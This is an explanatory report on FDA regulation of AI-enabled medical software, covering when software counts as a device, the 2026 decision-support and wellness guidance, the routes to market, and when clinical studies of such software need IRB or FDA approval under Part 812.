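# FDA regulation of AI-enabled medical devices and its effect on clinical studies

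## When does the FDA treat AI software as a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the safety and effectiveness of drugs and medical devices. Medical devices range from tongue depressors to pacemakers, and they include software. Some of that software uses artificial intelligence (AI), such as programs that mark suspicious areas on a mammogram or find an irregular rhythm in a heart tracing. An AI-enabled device is a medical device that uses AI for at least one of its medical functions. The earliest one on the FDA's public list dates from 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

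If software meets the legal definition of a medical device and poses moderate or high risk, a company generally needs the FDA's authorization before selling it, and a research team may also need permission to test it on patients. Neither requirement applies to software outside that definition, even if doctors rely on it heavily. Congress narrowed the definition in 2016, and in January 2026 the FDA relaxed its enforcement in borderline cases.

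Since November 16, 2026, new FDA pages have used "super intelligence (SI)" instead of "artificial intelligence" because Executive Order 14434 directs federal agencies to make the change. According to an FDA notice (2026), the new term covers the same technologies. Earlier documents remain as written, and the change gives manufacturers no new duties.

### Intended use

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reproduces, defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article, or a component or accessory of one, that meets any of three tests: official drug compendia recognize it; its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease; or its maker intends it to affect the structure or a function of the body. The third test excludes products that work mainly by chemical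 action or by being metabolized, which are usually drugs.

Under this wording, whether software is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker intends, not on how it works, so the same test applies to a neural network and a spreadsheet formula. The FDA distinguishes between a product's intended use and its indications for use. Intended use is the product's general purpose. Indications for use are narrower and specify the disease or condition the product addresses and the patients it is for.

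For example, software that analyzes a person's retina for signs of disease is a medical device, but software that analyzes the same retina to unlock a door is not, even though their code might be nearly identical.

The FDA uses evidence to judge what a company intends its product to do. *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021) revised the rules on which evidence counts. A company that asks the agency for a determination has to submit the claims it plans to make in public, and those claims can make a consumer product a medical device. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, over a feature called "Blood Pressure Insights". According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), the FDA alleged that WHOOP had marketed the feature without clearance while describing daily blood pressure estimates and "medical grade" insights.

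Researchers face the same test. *New Published FDA Guidance*, a note from Northeastern University's research office, advises investigators that a study's aims, participants and outcome measures all affect whether it is device research.

### What Congress took out of the definition

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed five kinds of software function from the definition of a medical device. Four are fairly simple: administrative support for a health care facility, such as billing and scheduling; encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, if unrelated to disease; electronic patient records; and the transfer, storage or display of test results and device data. The last two exclusions do not apply if the software interprets the records or data.

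The fifth kind is clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a clinician decide what to do about a patient. It escapes the definition only if it meets four conditions, which the FDA numbers as Criterion 1 to Criterion 4:

1. Input: the maker does not intend the software to collect, process or analyze medical images, signals from devices that test samples such as blood (in vitro diagnostics), or patterns or signals from a system that measures the body, such as a heart monitor.
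2. Information: the software displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. Recommendation: the software supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Independent review: the software enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

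Congress excluded software functions rather than whole products from the definition of a medical device, so one product can contain both excluded and regulated functions. The FDA cannot regulate the excluded function in such a product, but it may consider how that function affects the regulated one. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring a records, data-display or decision-support function back under the definition after finding that its use would probably have serious health consequences, publishing the evidence and taking comments for at least 30 days.

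The same part of the statute preserves the FDA's enforcement discretion. The FDA has no device authority over an excluded function, whereas a function under enforcement discretion is still legally a device. The agency has announced only that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements for that function, and it could change that policy without action by Congress.

### Why image analysis never escapes

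*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on the exclusion, explains how the agency reads each condition. The guidance is not binding, but developers plan around it. The statute itself leaves little room for argument about images. It excludes decision support "unless" its purpose is to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, so a program that takes an image as input and serves a medical purpose does not qualify, even if its results are fully explained and a radiologist checks every one.

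The FDA defines "medical image" and "analysis" broadly. Medical images include CT, X-ray, ultrasound and MRI scans, pathology slides, and photographs of skin taken for a medical purpose. Pictures taken for other reasons also count if the software analyzes them for a medical purpose. Analysis includes enhancing an image, measuring something in it or identifying normal anatomy.

A radiologist's report that a suspicious breast lesion is present counts as medical information, so a program that uses the report can satisfy the input condition, unlike a program that analyzes the mammogram itself.

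Signals are harder to classify. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyzes a pattern fails the input condition. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two and gives examples. Vital signs taken at separate clinic visits are generally not a pattern, but hourly pulse and oxygen readings are, as are five successive intervals between heartbeats from a portable heart monitor. The average number of steps that a patient with chronic lung disease walks per day is acceptable input. Developers whose data fall between these examples have to guess or ask the FDA.

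For software that uses ordinary medical record data, the independent-review condition usually decides whether the FDA treats it as a device, and the condition is demanding for AI. The FDA recommends that the developer explain in plain language the intended users and patients, the required inputs, how the algorithm was built and validated, and the data behind it. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected values in the patient's data. Software that uses machine learning can still meet the condition, since the FDA lists AI techniques among the methods a developer might describe.

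In one of the FDA's examples, a program reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options for the doctor. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA still treats the program as a device because the doctor cannot see which inputs it used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation.

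### What changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support and its 2019 guidance on wellness products. It reissued the new decision-support guidance on January 29 with a small correction.

The main change for decision support concerns software that gives a single, specific output rather than a list of options. In 2022 the FDA held that such software failed the recommendation condition and was a device. The agency still holds that a specific output or directive fails the condition, but it now intends to exercise enforcement discretion where only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets every other condition. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the 2022 and new guidance, notes that the new guidance also gives a risk score as an example of software the FDA will leave alone, whereas the 2022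 guidance ruled out software that produced one.

In 2022, the FDA treated software that supports time-critical decisions as failing the recommendation condition. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency now counts under the independent-review condition instead. The agency's reason is automation bias, the human tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which grows when there is no time to consider other information. Enforcement discretion is available only to software that fails the conditions solely because it gives a single recommendation, so software that gives one recommendation for an urgent decision does not qualify.

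The FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of nearly identical products, one regulated and one not. For each pair, Faruq and Deoras name the condition that the regulated product fails to meet.

| Software the FDA intends to leave alone | Variant that stays under FDA oversight | Condition the variant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Independent review |
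| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Input |
| Drafts a report summary, with a diagnosis, from a radiologist's findings | Analyzes the image itself to produce the findings | Input |
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Does the same for acute back pain after trauma | Independent review |

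Lawyers disagree about how much the new documents change. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026) argues that they are not wholesale revisions. Another National Law Review (2026) article stresses that the FDA loosened positions it had defended only a year earlier, when it denied a citizen petition against the 2022 guidance. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) finds the treatment of single outputs "a bit confusing", which is understandable because the FDA kept the rule but announced that it would often not apply it. McDermott describes qualifying software as exempt from the device definition. This overstates the change, because the software is still a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the device requirements against it.

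Two complaints about the FDA's revised guidance seem well founded. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) both note that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Developers therefore cannot be sure when it is enough for their software to give one answer. Covington adds that the agency kept an interpretation of the statute that many believe goes beyond what Congress intended.

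The wellness document had a larger effect on consumer products. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a wearable that estimates blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation without piercing the skin can qualify as a wellness product. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), the product must be low risk, and its maker must not intend it to diagnose or treat disease or to replace an authorized device. Its outputs must not prompt specific clinical action, and it may show values that resemble clinical ones only if the maker has validated them.

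According to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), the FDA previously regarded blood pressure products as inherently medical devices because of their link to hypertension. A blood pressure feature like WHOOP's might now qualify as a general wellness product if its marketing makes no medical claims. The revised guidance does not address AI, and it is often unclear whether AI analysis sold alongside a wearable counts as a medical device.

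### Risk classes and routes to market

Once software is a device, its risk class largely determines which FDA requirements the maker must meet. Class I is for low-risk devices, Class II for moderate risk and Class III for high risk. General controls apply to all three, and include registering the company, listing the device, running a quality system and reporting adverse events. Under the statute, these controls are sufficient for Class I devices, most of which need no FDA review before sale. Most AI-enabled devices so far have been Class II.

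The usual route for a Class II device is the 510(k), named after a section of the Act. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, comparing intended use, technological characteristics and performance. Because the comparison is with an existing device, the maker can often show this without a clinical trial. The FDA "clears" products that meet this standard.

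De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no suitable predecessor. The FDA evaluates the product itself and, if it grants the request, creates a new device type with its own requirements. Makers of similar software can then use the 510(k) route, with the De Novo product as their comparison.

Premarket approval (PMA) is the most demanding route, and most Class III devices need it. The maker must supply evidence, including clinical evidence, that the device itself is safe and effective, not just similar to another product. Only devices that pass this review are "approved" in the strict sense, although headline writers tend to use the word for every AI product with FDA authorization.

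### Four products, sorted

A program that reads mammograms and highlights possible cancers is a device because it analyzes a medical image. The FDA also holds that software fails the information and recommendation conditions of the exemption for clinical decision support if it detects abnormalities and grades their severity. Most such products go through the 510(k) process.

The FDA also considers a sepsis alert a device, but for different reasons. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospital software often looks for it in routine records of laboratory results, diagnoses and occasional vital signs. These inputs can meet the input condition. However, the FDA says the alert fails the recommendation and independent-review conditions because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision.

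The dispute over the statute matters here because the four conditions do not mention urgency or single outputs. A nurse with minutes to act can hardly review the basis of an alarm, which supports the FDA's reading. But the statutory test is about what the software enables, and a developer could argue that an alert with its full reasoning attached meets it. The FDA's reading is the more natural one for an alarm meant to trigger immediate treatment, but it is less clearly right for a slower risk score that a doctor consults on a morning round. How far the FDA enforces its view against alerts that hospitals run without FDA review is a separate question.

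A guideline lookup tool for doctors is usually not a device. The FDA gives the example of software that uses a patient's diagnosis and other record information to show the doctor current treatment guidelines for influenza or hypertension. Such a tool remains a non-device only if the doctor can see the source and has time to read it. A version built on a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) is harder to classify. McDermott warns developers of such tools to consider whether a doctor could access enough of the training data to review the basis of an answer, and the FDA has not settled how much access is enough.

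A symptom chatbot for patients is a device under the text of the law, but its status in practice is the least certain of the four. The decision-support exclusion covers only recommendations to health care professionals, and the FDA concludes that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. The wellness exclusion is unlikely to apply, since a tool that suggests what a rash or chest pain might mean is plainly related to disease. The FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules against some low-risk patient tools under its other digital health policies.

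General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because their makers can say that they sell an all-round assistant and that users bring the medical questions. When the new guidance came out, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told Fox News that where a product simply provides information, as ChatGPT or Google does, "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He added that the agency would guard against major safety concerns. His remarks described the agency's priorities and did not change the legal definition of a device. In March 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designation, a status meant to speed the development and review of promising devices, to a patient-facing generative AI product from RecovryAI, which suggests that it regards at least some of these products as devices. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how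 it should regulate generative AI devices.

### The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized. Laurent (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, counted 1,614 entries in the agency's downloadable file on September 5, 2026. The latest decision in the file was made on June 29, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor that follows the list. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) gives the previous total as 1,451 and reports that no listed device uses generative AI.

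The FDA authorized ten AI-enabled devices in the first ten years and 253 in 2024 alone, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, which analyzed an earlier version of the FDA's list with 1,247 devices. Of those, 1,195 (96%) came through the 510(k) route. Radiology accounts for 1,104 (76%) of the 1,451 devices authorized through the end of 2025. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* (2026) found that growth was concentrated in specialties that rely heavily on images, with little in many others that see large numbers of patients.

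The law probably explains part of that imbalance. Software that reads scans cannot use the decision-support exclusion, so it has to go through the FDA, while software that works from written records often does not. The list is therefore a poor measure of how much AI doctors use. It is incomplete even for authorized devices, and the FDA cautions that it is "not a comprehensive resource". The agency finds entries by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. On its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* page, it encourages companies to put the relevant information in those summaries so that a future version of the list can identify devices built on large language models.

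## When does a study of AI software need the FDA's permission?

Many studies of AI software can begin without the FDA's permission, even when the software is a medical device that can't yet be legally sold. They still need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on human subjects at a hospital or university. The FDA must approve a study in advance mainly when the study could seriously harm its participants.

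A research team can determine whether its study needs the FDA's permission by answering four questions in order. Is the software a device? Is the study a clinical investigation, the FDA's term for a study of a device's safety or effectiveness that involves human subjects? Does an exemption cover the study? If not, does the study pose a significant risk? The rules are in Part 812 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, titled *Investigational Device Exemptions*. The FDA issued them in 1980 with physical products in mind, and they apply to software in the same way.

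An investigational device exemption (IDE) is permission to use a device in a study without meeting the requirements for sale, such as 510(k) clearance, premarket approval, registration and most manufacturing rules. Confusingly, some studies are exempt from Part 812 itself and need no IDE.

If the software is not a device, Part 812 does not apply, though the study may still need IRB review as research on people. However, Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, tells its investigators in *Guidance for Deploying Medical Image-based Software* that most decision-support tools in research studies count as regulated devices.

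Smith (2024), in *FDA AI/ML Enabled Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, a University of Kentucky presentation for researchers, describes an FDA policy under which licensed practitioners who build software only for their own practice or group sometimes do not count as manufacturers. A doctor who intends other physicians to use the software would be a manufacturer, and Smith suggests that such a developer get a formal risk determination. Academic teams that hope to spread their software to other hospitals should probably not rely on the policy.

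### Is the study a clinical investigation?

Part 812 covers research that both involves one or more subjects and aims to determine whether a device is safe or effective.

A study's aim determines whether a device is under study or is only a tool. A decision guide from the NIH Clinical Center, the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health, gives the example of an MRI scanner that measures tumors in a cancer drug trial. The trial tests the drug, so Part 812 does not apply to the scanner. AI software can also be a tool, for instance when it extracts data from medical records or assigns participants to groups.

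Mass General Brigham warns that software developed for clinical use very rarely counts as a tool rather than an investigational device. A program that outlines and measures tumors can be a tool if earlier work has established it as a valid method. If the study also examines how accurate the measurements are, the program is an investigational device.

The hospital system also distinguishes research from ordinary use. Once developers have finished the research on an algorithm's safety and effectiveness, clinical leaders may approve it for operational use. Staff can then monitor and improve it without IRB review, but any new research question must go back to the IRB. The distinction is debatable, since a hospital that closely monitors a new algorithm in its first months may collect much the same data as a study would.

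For devices already on the market, the FDA looks at whether the research changes patients' care. The FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025) explains that analysis of existing records generally falls outside Part 812, even if doctors used the device for a purpose the FDA never authorized. Researchers may need an investigational device exemption (IDE) if they want to establish safety and effectiveness and their data collection would influence treatment. In one of the guidance's examples, a company studies a new use of a marketed device under a protocol that sets enrollment, implantation and follow-up. The company must apply to the FDA if the device poses a serious risk, even though it takes the long-term outcomes from routine insurance claims.

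Whether a study has human subjects is a harder question for AI research, because so much of it uses old records with the names removed. Under the Common Rule, the general federal rule on research with human subjects, a study that uses only de-identified data does not count as human-subjects research. The FDA has no such exclusion. Part 812 defines a subject as a person who takes part in an investigation as a control, or "on whom or on whose specimen" researchers use the device. This applies even if the researchers don't know who the person is. If a laboratory tries out a new test on anonymous leftover blood, for example, the donors are subjects.

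A CT scan is not a specimen in the ordinary sense, but NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence* interprets FDA regulations as treating such data as a human subject, much like a biological specimen. Under that interpretation, a team that uses machine learning on human data to find people who might develop a disease needs IRB review, even if all the data are de-identified and the team is only training the model. Mass General Brigham also includes de-identified data in its definition of research on investigational software.

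The text of the regulation does not go that far. It mentions specimens but not data, and fitting a model to scans is not yet a test of whether the model is safe or effective, although most such projects go on to measure accuracy on held-out cases. The FDA has been less explicit than the NIH. In its final rule *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023), the FDA agreed that an IRB can approve a clinical investigation that uses data already collected, which implies that such a study can be a clinical investigation. But when commenters listed examples of research on records, the FDA's reply applied only if those studies qualified as clinical investigations. Two universities could reasonably give their researchers different answers, and a team that expects to send its results to the FDA has the most reason to follow the more cautious one.

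### The exemptions

Part 812 exempts seven categories of study, several of which cover things like veterinary devices and products from before 1976. Three matter for AI.

Studies of a legally marketed device are exempt if researchers use the device as labeled. For example, a team can compare a cleared mammography program with unaided reading without an IDE if it uses the program only for the patients and role the FDA cleared it for.

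Consumer preference testing is exempt if it does not aim to determine safety or effectiveness and puts nobody at risk. A study of which screen layout radiologists prefer would qualify, unless it also measured their accuracy.

The diagnostic exemption is the one on which most studies of unauthorized diagnostic AI depend. The sponsor, meaning whoever initiates the study, has to follow certain labeling rules for diagnostic products, and the testing has to meet four conditions:

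1. It is noninvasive.
2. It does not require an invasive sampling procedure that presents significant risk.
3. It does not by design or intention introduce energy into a subject.
4. Nobody uses it as a diagnostic procedure without confirming the diagnosis by another, medically established product or procedure.

Software that reads existing images or records rarely fails the first three conditions. A noninvasive device does not pierce the skin or enter the body beyond certain points, though Part 812 counts a simple blood draw as noninvasive. According to the NIH Clinical Center's guide, a biopsy of a major organ is an example of sampling that presents significant risk. Energy includes X-rays, light, heat and magnetic fields. Software can analyze an X-ray that a doctor ordered for the patient's care because the study adds no energy, but a study whose protocol calls for an extra scan does not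 meet the condition.

### What counts as confirmation?

The fourth condition is harder to apply, because Part 812 does not define confirmation and institutions read it differently.

According to the NIH Clinical Center, test results should not influence a patient's treatment or management until an established method has supplied the diagnosis. If a study does not use the results for treatment decisions, no confirmation is necessary. The Clinical Center also warns that established methods may be inadequate to confirm the output of a test based on new technology. This could matter for AI that predicts something no current test can show, such as a disease years before its symptoms.

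Mass General Brigham gives investigators two examples of arrangements that may satisfy the condition. In the first, called shadow mode, the software runs on live patient data, but only the standard process produces the diagnosis. In the second, the software is available in radiologists' normal workflow, and the study reminds them to use independent judgment and lets them choose whether to use the output. The guidance, which is marked as a draft, urges investigators to describe the arrangement in the protocol and to document that their department does not run such software without human oversight.

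The University of Kentucky is more cautious. Smith's presentation suggests limiting the diagnostic exemption to studies that reuse existing data or images, involve no interaction or intervention with human subjects, and do not pass the data to a software company. Its typical case is software that a team builds from existing images or leftover tissue, without returning results to subjects or their doctors.

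| Study arrangement | Mass General Brigham | University of Kentucky's suggested limits |
|---|---|---|
| Software runs on archived scans, no results returned | Exempt | Exempt, if no software company receives the data |
| Software runs on new scans in shadow mode | Exempt | Unclear, since the limits refer to existing data |
| Radiologist sees the output and may ignore it | May be exempt | Not exempt |

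Kentucky's limits are stricter than the regulation. The four conditions do not restrict the exemption to old data or mention who receives the data. The limit on recipients probably reflects concern about privacy or commercial use, which an IRB can deal with separately. The suggestions are best read as a margin of safety, and a shadow-mode study that does not follow them can still meet the four conditions.

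Mass General Brigham's second example is harder to defend. A radiologist who has seen the software's marks on a scan is not obviously confirming them by "another" procedure. The FDA raised the problem of automation bias in its decision-support guidance, and a reminder to use independent judgment may not remove that bias. Further tests can confirm or refute a mark, but if the software marks nothing and the radiologist looks less carefully as a result, no one confirms the negative result. The example is also hard to reconcile with the hospital system's own flowchart, which sends any study in which the algorithm will "aid, or improve, or otherwise impact clinical diagnosis" to a risk determination.

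A protocol can reduce the problem by having the radiologist record a complete diagnosis by the established method before seeing the software's output. But if the radiologist is allowed to revise that diagnosis afterward, the software can still change the patient's care, and the argument for the exemption weakens again.

### Significant or nonsignificant risk?

A study that no exemption covers belongs to one of two classes. Part 812 defines a significant risk device as one that meets any of these criteria:

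1. Its maker intends it as an implant, and it presents a potential for serious risk to a subject's health, safety or welfare.
2. Its maker presents it as supporting or sustaining human life, and it presents a potential for such risk.
3. Its use has substantial importance for the diagnosis, treatment, cure or relief of disease, or for protecting health in some other way, and it presents a potential for such risk.
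4. It otherwise presents a potential for such risk.

All four categories of significant risk device require a potential for serious risk, so an important diagnostic use is not enough on its own. Software that detects cancer has a use of substantial importance, but a study of it poses a nonsignificant risk if its errors could not seriously harm participants.

Smith's presentation suggests that IRBs struggle to decide whether to judge the risk of the current study or the risk of the device once hospitals use it widely. The definition refers to risk to "a subject", meaning a participant in the investigation, which favors judging the current study. The FDA's *Significant Risk and Nonsignificant Risk Medical Device Studies* (2006) advises IRBs, investigators and sponsors on how to tell the two classes apart. Mass General Brigham refers its investigators to that guidance and bases the judgment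 on the harm that could result from participation in the study, including use of the device. The same program can therefore pose a significant risk in one study and not in another.

For AI software, Mass General Brigham suggests considering how serious the condition is, how automated the software is, how much human oversight it has, and what happens if it gives a false positive or false negative. The life-support criterion may apply to an algorithm that only recommends life-sustaining treatment, as well as to one that automatically adjusts a machine keeping a patient alive.

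Smith offers a fuller list of risk factors, which she credits to Eran Odor of Advarra, a company that runs IRBs. Risk is higher when the condition is life-threatening rather than mild, the input is images or signals rather than ordinary record data, the user is a layperson rather than a health professional, the decision is urgent, the logic is incomprehensible rather than transparent, and the output is a single directive rather than a list of options. Smith cautions that the FDA did not write its digital health guidance for IRBs or clinical trials, so IRBs have to extrapolate. Some of the factors fit poorly. For example, whether software analyzes images determines whether it is a device, but an image program in a well-supervised study may endanger patients less than a text-based one without supervision.

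The sponsor first judges whether the study poses a significant risk. If it believes the risk is nonsignificant, it gives the IRB a brief explanation, and the board decides for itself. If the board agrees and approves the study, the sponsor is considered to have an approved IDE without applying to the FDA. This is called an abbreviated IDE. If the board finds a significant risk, the sponsor has to report that finding to the FDA within five working days of learning of it and cannot begin the study without applying to the agency for an IDE.

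The FDA makes the final decision on whether a study needs an application. It can require one even if an IRB found that the study poses a nonsignificant risk, and it can return an application it considers unnecessary. In practice, its power over nonsignificant risk studies is limited because sponsors file nothing with the agency before starting. The FDA may first learn of such a study when something goes wrong or when the sponsor includes the results in a marketing submission. Oversight of these studies therefore depends heavily on whether local IRBs understand the software.

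### Applying to the FDA

For a significant risk study, the sponsor sends the FDA an IDE application. It includes a report of all earlier testing, the protocol with an argument that it is scientifically sound, an analysis of the risks to subjects, the consent forms, the labeling and any price the sponsor will charge. The study may begin once the IRB has approved it and the FDA has either approved the application or not objected within 30 days of receiving it. The FDA may refuse if the risks outweigh the expected benefits and knowledge, if the study is unsound, if consent is inadequate, or if there is reason to believe that the device does not work.

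AI software is easy to change during a study, and Part 812 has rules for such changes. The application has to describe each change the sponsor anticipates. A later change that significantly alters the design or basic operation needs the FDA's prior approval. Smaller changes that respond to what the study has found need only a notice within five working days, with supporting evidence. The Code of Federal Regulations has no examples involving software, so the sponsor has to judge whether retraining its model mid-study is a significant change. Listing planned retraining in the application would be safer.

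### What the sponsor owes during the study

| Obligation | Exempt study | Nonsignificant risk (abbreviated IDE) | Significant risk (approved IDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval before starting | No | No | Yes |
| IRB approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Informed consent, unless the IRB waives it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Investigational device label | No, but diagnostic labeling rules may apply | Yes | Yes |
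| Monitoring of investigators | Not under Part 812 | Yes | Yes |
| Progress reports at least yearly | Not under Part 812 | To the IRB | To the IRB and the FDA |
| Ban on promotion | Not under Part 812 | Yes | Yes |

Smith notes that exempt studies must still follow the FDA's separate regulations on consent and IRB review, although they typically qualify for a faster form of review. One section of Part 812 also still applies to them. Under it, an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules, or submits false information, can lose the right to conduct any study that supports an FDA application, including studies of drugs and foods.

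The label on an investigational device must begin "CAUTION—Investigational device" and state that federal law limits the device to investigational use. It must also describe hazards and known adverse effects, and may not claim that the device is safe or effective for the purpose under study. Some of these provisions, such as those on quantity of contents, batch numbers, and the return or disposal of units, don't fit software well. Mass General Brigham tells AI researchers to enter "Not applicable" in its device-tracking fields, because the software runs on an internal system and isn't given to participants.

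Monitoring means that the sponsor oversees the investigators and either corrects those who depart from the plan or ends their participation. An investigator who learns of a serious and unexpected harm from the device must tell the sponsor and the IRB within ten working days. The sponsor must investigate immediately and report its evaluation to the FDA, the IRBs and the other investigators within ten working days of first being notified. If it concludes that the risk to subjects is unreasonable, it must stop the affected parts of the study within five working days.

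These reporting duties work only if someone notices the harm. A missed diagnosis may be discovered only years later and may then look like an ordinary human oversight, so sponsors of AI studies could follow the rules and still report very little.

An abbreviated IDE requires fewer records than a full one. The sponsor must record the device's name and intended use, the study's objectives, why the risk is nonsignificant, the names of investigators and review boards, and any complaints and adverse effects. Investigators must document each subject's consent. In a study of a significant risk device, investigators must also keep full case histories, including each subject's exposure to the device, and sign agreements that cover their financial interests. Sponsors and investigators must keep the required records for two years after the study ends or after the records are no longer needed for a marketing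 submission, whichever is later.

The promotion ban probably affects AI startups most, since they often test a product and look for customers at the same time. A sponsor or investigator may not promote or test market the device, claim that it is safe or effective for the use under study, prolong the study unnecessarily, or charge more than the cost of making, researching, developing and handling it. A paid pilot at a hospital can break these rules if the price includes a profit or the company claims on its website that the software catches cancers that doctors miss.

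An academic who starts and runs a study has the duties of both sponsor and investigator. A doctor testing a home-built algorithm may not realize that this includes the work a company would usually do as sponsor.

### Consent, and when an IRB can waive it

The FDA generally requires each subject to give informed consent before taking part in a study. Until recently, its regulations allowed exceptions only in life-threatening situations, certain military operations and emergency research. This rule was impractical for studies of thousands of old scans. The Cures Act of 2016 let the FDA add an exception for research with minimal risk. From 2017, the agency did not object when institutional review boards (IRBs) waived consent for such research, and its regulation on these waivers took effect on January 22, 2024.

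An IRB may waive consent, or leave out some of its elements, if it finds and documents all of the following:

1. The study involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The team could not practicably carry out the study without the waiver.
3. If the study uses identifiable private information or specimens, the team could not practicably carry it out without them in that form.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
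5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects or their legal representatives will receive additional pertinent information afterward.

The criteria match those in the Common Rule, so a board can apply one standard to research that falls under both.

Whether a study qualifies for a waiver of consent depends mostly on whether it could "practicably" be done with consent. The FDA explains that this can be impracticable without being impossible. Limiting the study to people who consent might bias the results, or delay the study so long that the delay itself raises scientific or ethical concerns. Tracing people to ask them can also create a new privacy risk, because someone has to link anonymous material to names. An investigator's reluctance to ask is not a valid reason. The case for a waiver is easy to make for an archive of scans from patients who have moved or died. It is weaker when the patients will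 be in the clinic next week, since the FDA says researchers should use only consenting subjects if they can practicably do sound research that way.

Some commenters opposed the rule. One cited a review of participation and refusal rates which concluded that many people would not want to be enrolled in a study without their consent, and proposed that researchers seek consent from everyone they could practicably ask. The FDA answered that IRBs may consider whether the population would be likely to object, but it declined to require proof that most would agree, calling this unduly burdensome. It added that IRBs had granted similar waivers under the Common Rule for more than 30 years without evidence of lost public trust. That experience mostly predates the use of hospital records to build commercial AI, so it offers less reassurance about that use. Commenters also warned that linking several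 data sources can compromise people's privacy. The FDA replied that IRBs already have to check that a study protects privacy.

The FDA's 2006 guidance distinguishes minimal risk from nonsignificant risk. Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations, and it determines whether an IRB can waive consent. Nonsignificant risk means that the device lacks the potential for serious harm described in Part 812, and it determines whether the sponsor must apply to the FDA. A study can pose a nonsignificant risk that is still more than minimal, for instance if false alarms from the software would lead to some extra blood tests and return visits. The sponsor could then start the study without applying to the FDA but would still need the subjects' consent.

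AI that reads brain scans after a stroke or head injury may have to run before anyone can ask the patient for consent. A team that relies on the FDA's emergency exception from consent always needs a separate IDE application and the agency's written authorization, even if the device poses a nonsignificant risk.

### One lung-nodule detector, four protocols

Suppose a hospital has developed software that marks possible lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancers, on chest CT scans. The FDA lists lung-nodule detectors among its examples of computer-assisted detection, a type of Class II device, but it has not yet cleared this one. The hospital could study it in four ways.

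| Protocol | Likely category | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads old scans | Exempt | IRB |
| Software reads new scans in shadow mode | Exempt | IRB |
| Radiologist sees the marks beside the normal reading | Nonsignificant risk, though some IRBs may call it exempt | IRB |
| Software replaces a reader | Significant risk | IRB and FDA |

A team might run the software on archived scans from patients whose diagnoses are known. The study needs no new scans, so it exposes patients to no additional energy, and no result reaches a patient or doctor. Even Kentucky's strict reading allows this, unless the hospital passes the scans to an outside software company. Getting consent is probably impracticable, and the institutional review board (IRB) would likely waive it if the team removes the names or shows that it needs them. The main uncertainty is whether the study counts as a clinical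 investigation. The NIH's reading is that it does, so the team should take it to the IRB.

In **shadow mode**, the software analyzes each scan soon after it is taken, but the hospital hides the software's marks from everyone providing care. The standard reading alone determines the diagnosis, which satisfies Mass General Brigham's and the NIH's interpretations of the confirmation condition. The protocol should settle in advance what happens if a researcher opens the file and sees a large nodule that the radiologist missed. Telling the doctor is surely right for the patient, but it means the software has influenced care, so the team should have a second radiologist review the scan in every such case before anyone acts. Researchers could avoid the dilemma by waiting a long time to look at the output, but the missed cancers would then be harder to treat.

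In some studies, the radiologist reads the scan as usual, then sees the software's marks and may change the report. Under Mass General Brigham's examples, an IRB might accept such a study as exempt because the radiologist can ignore the software. Under the NIH's interpretation, the study is not exempt if a mark leads to a follow-up scan or biopsy before an established method has confirmed the finding. A risk determination is therefore the sounder choice.

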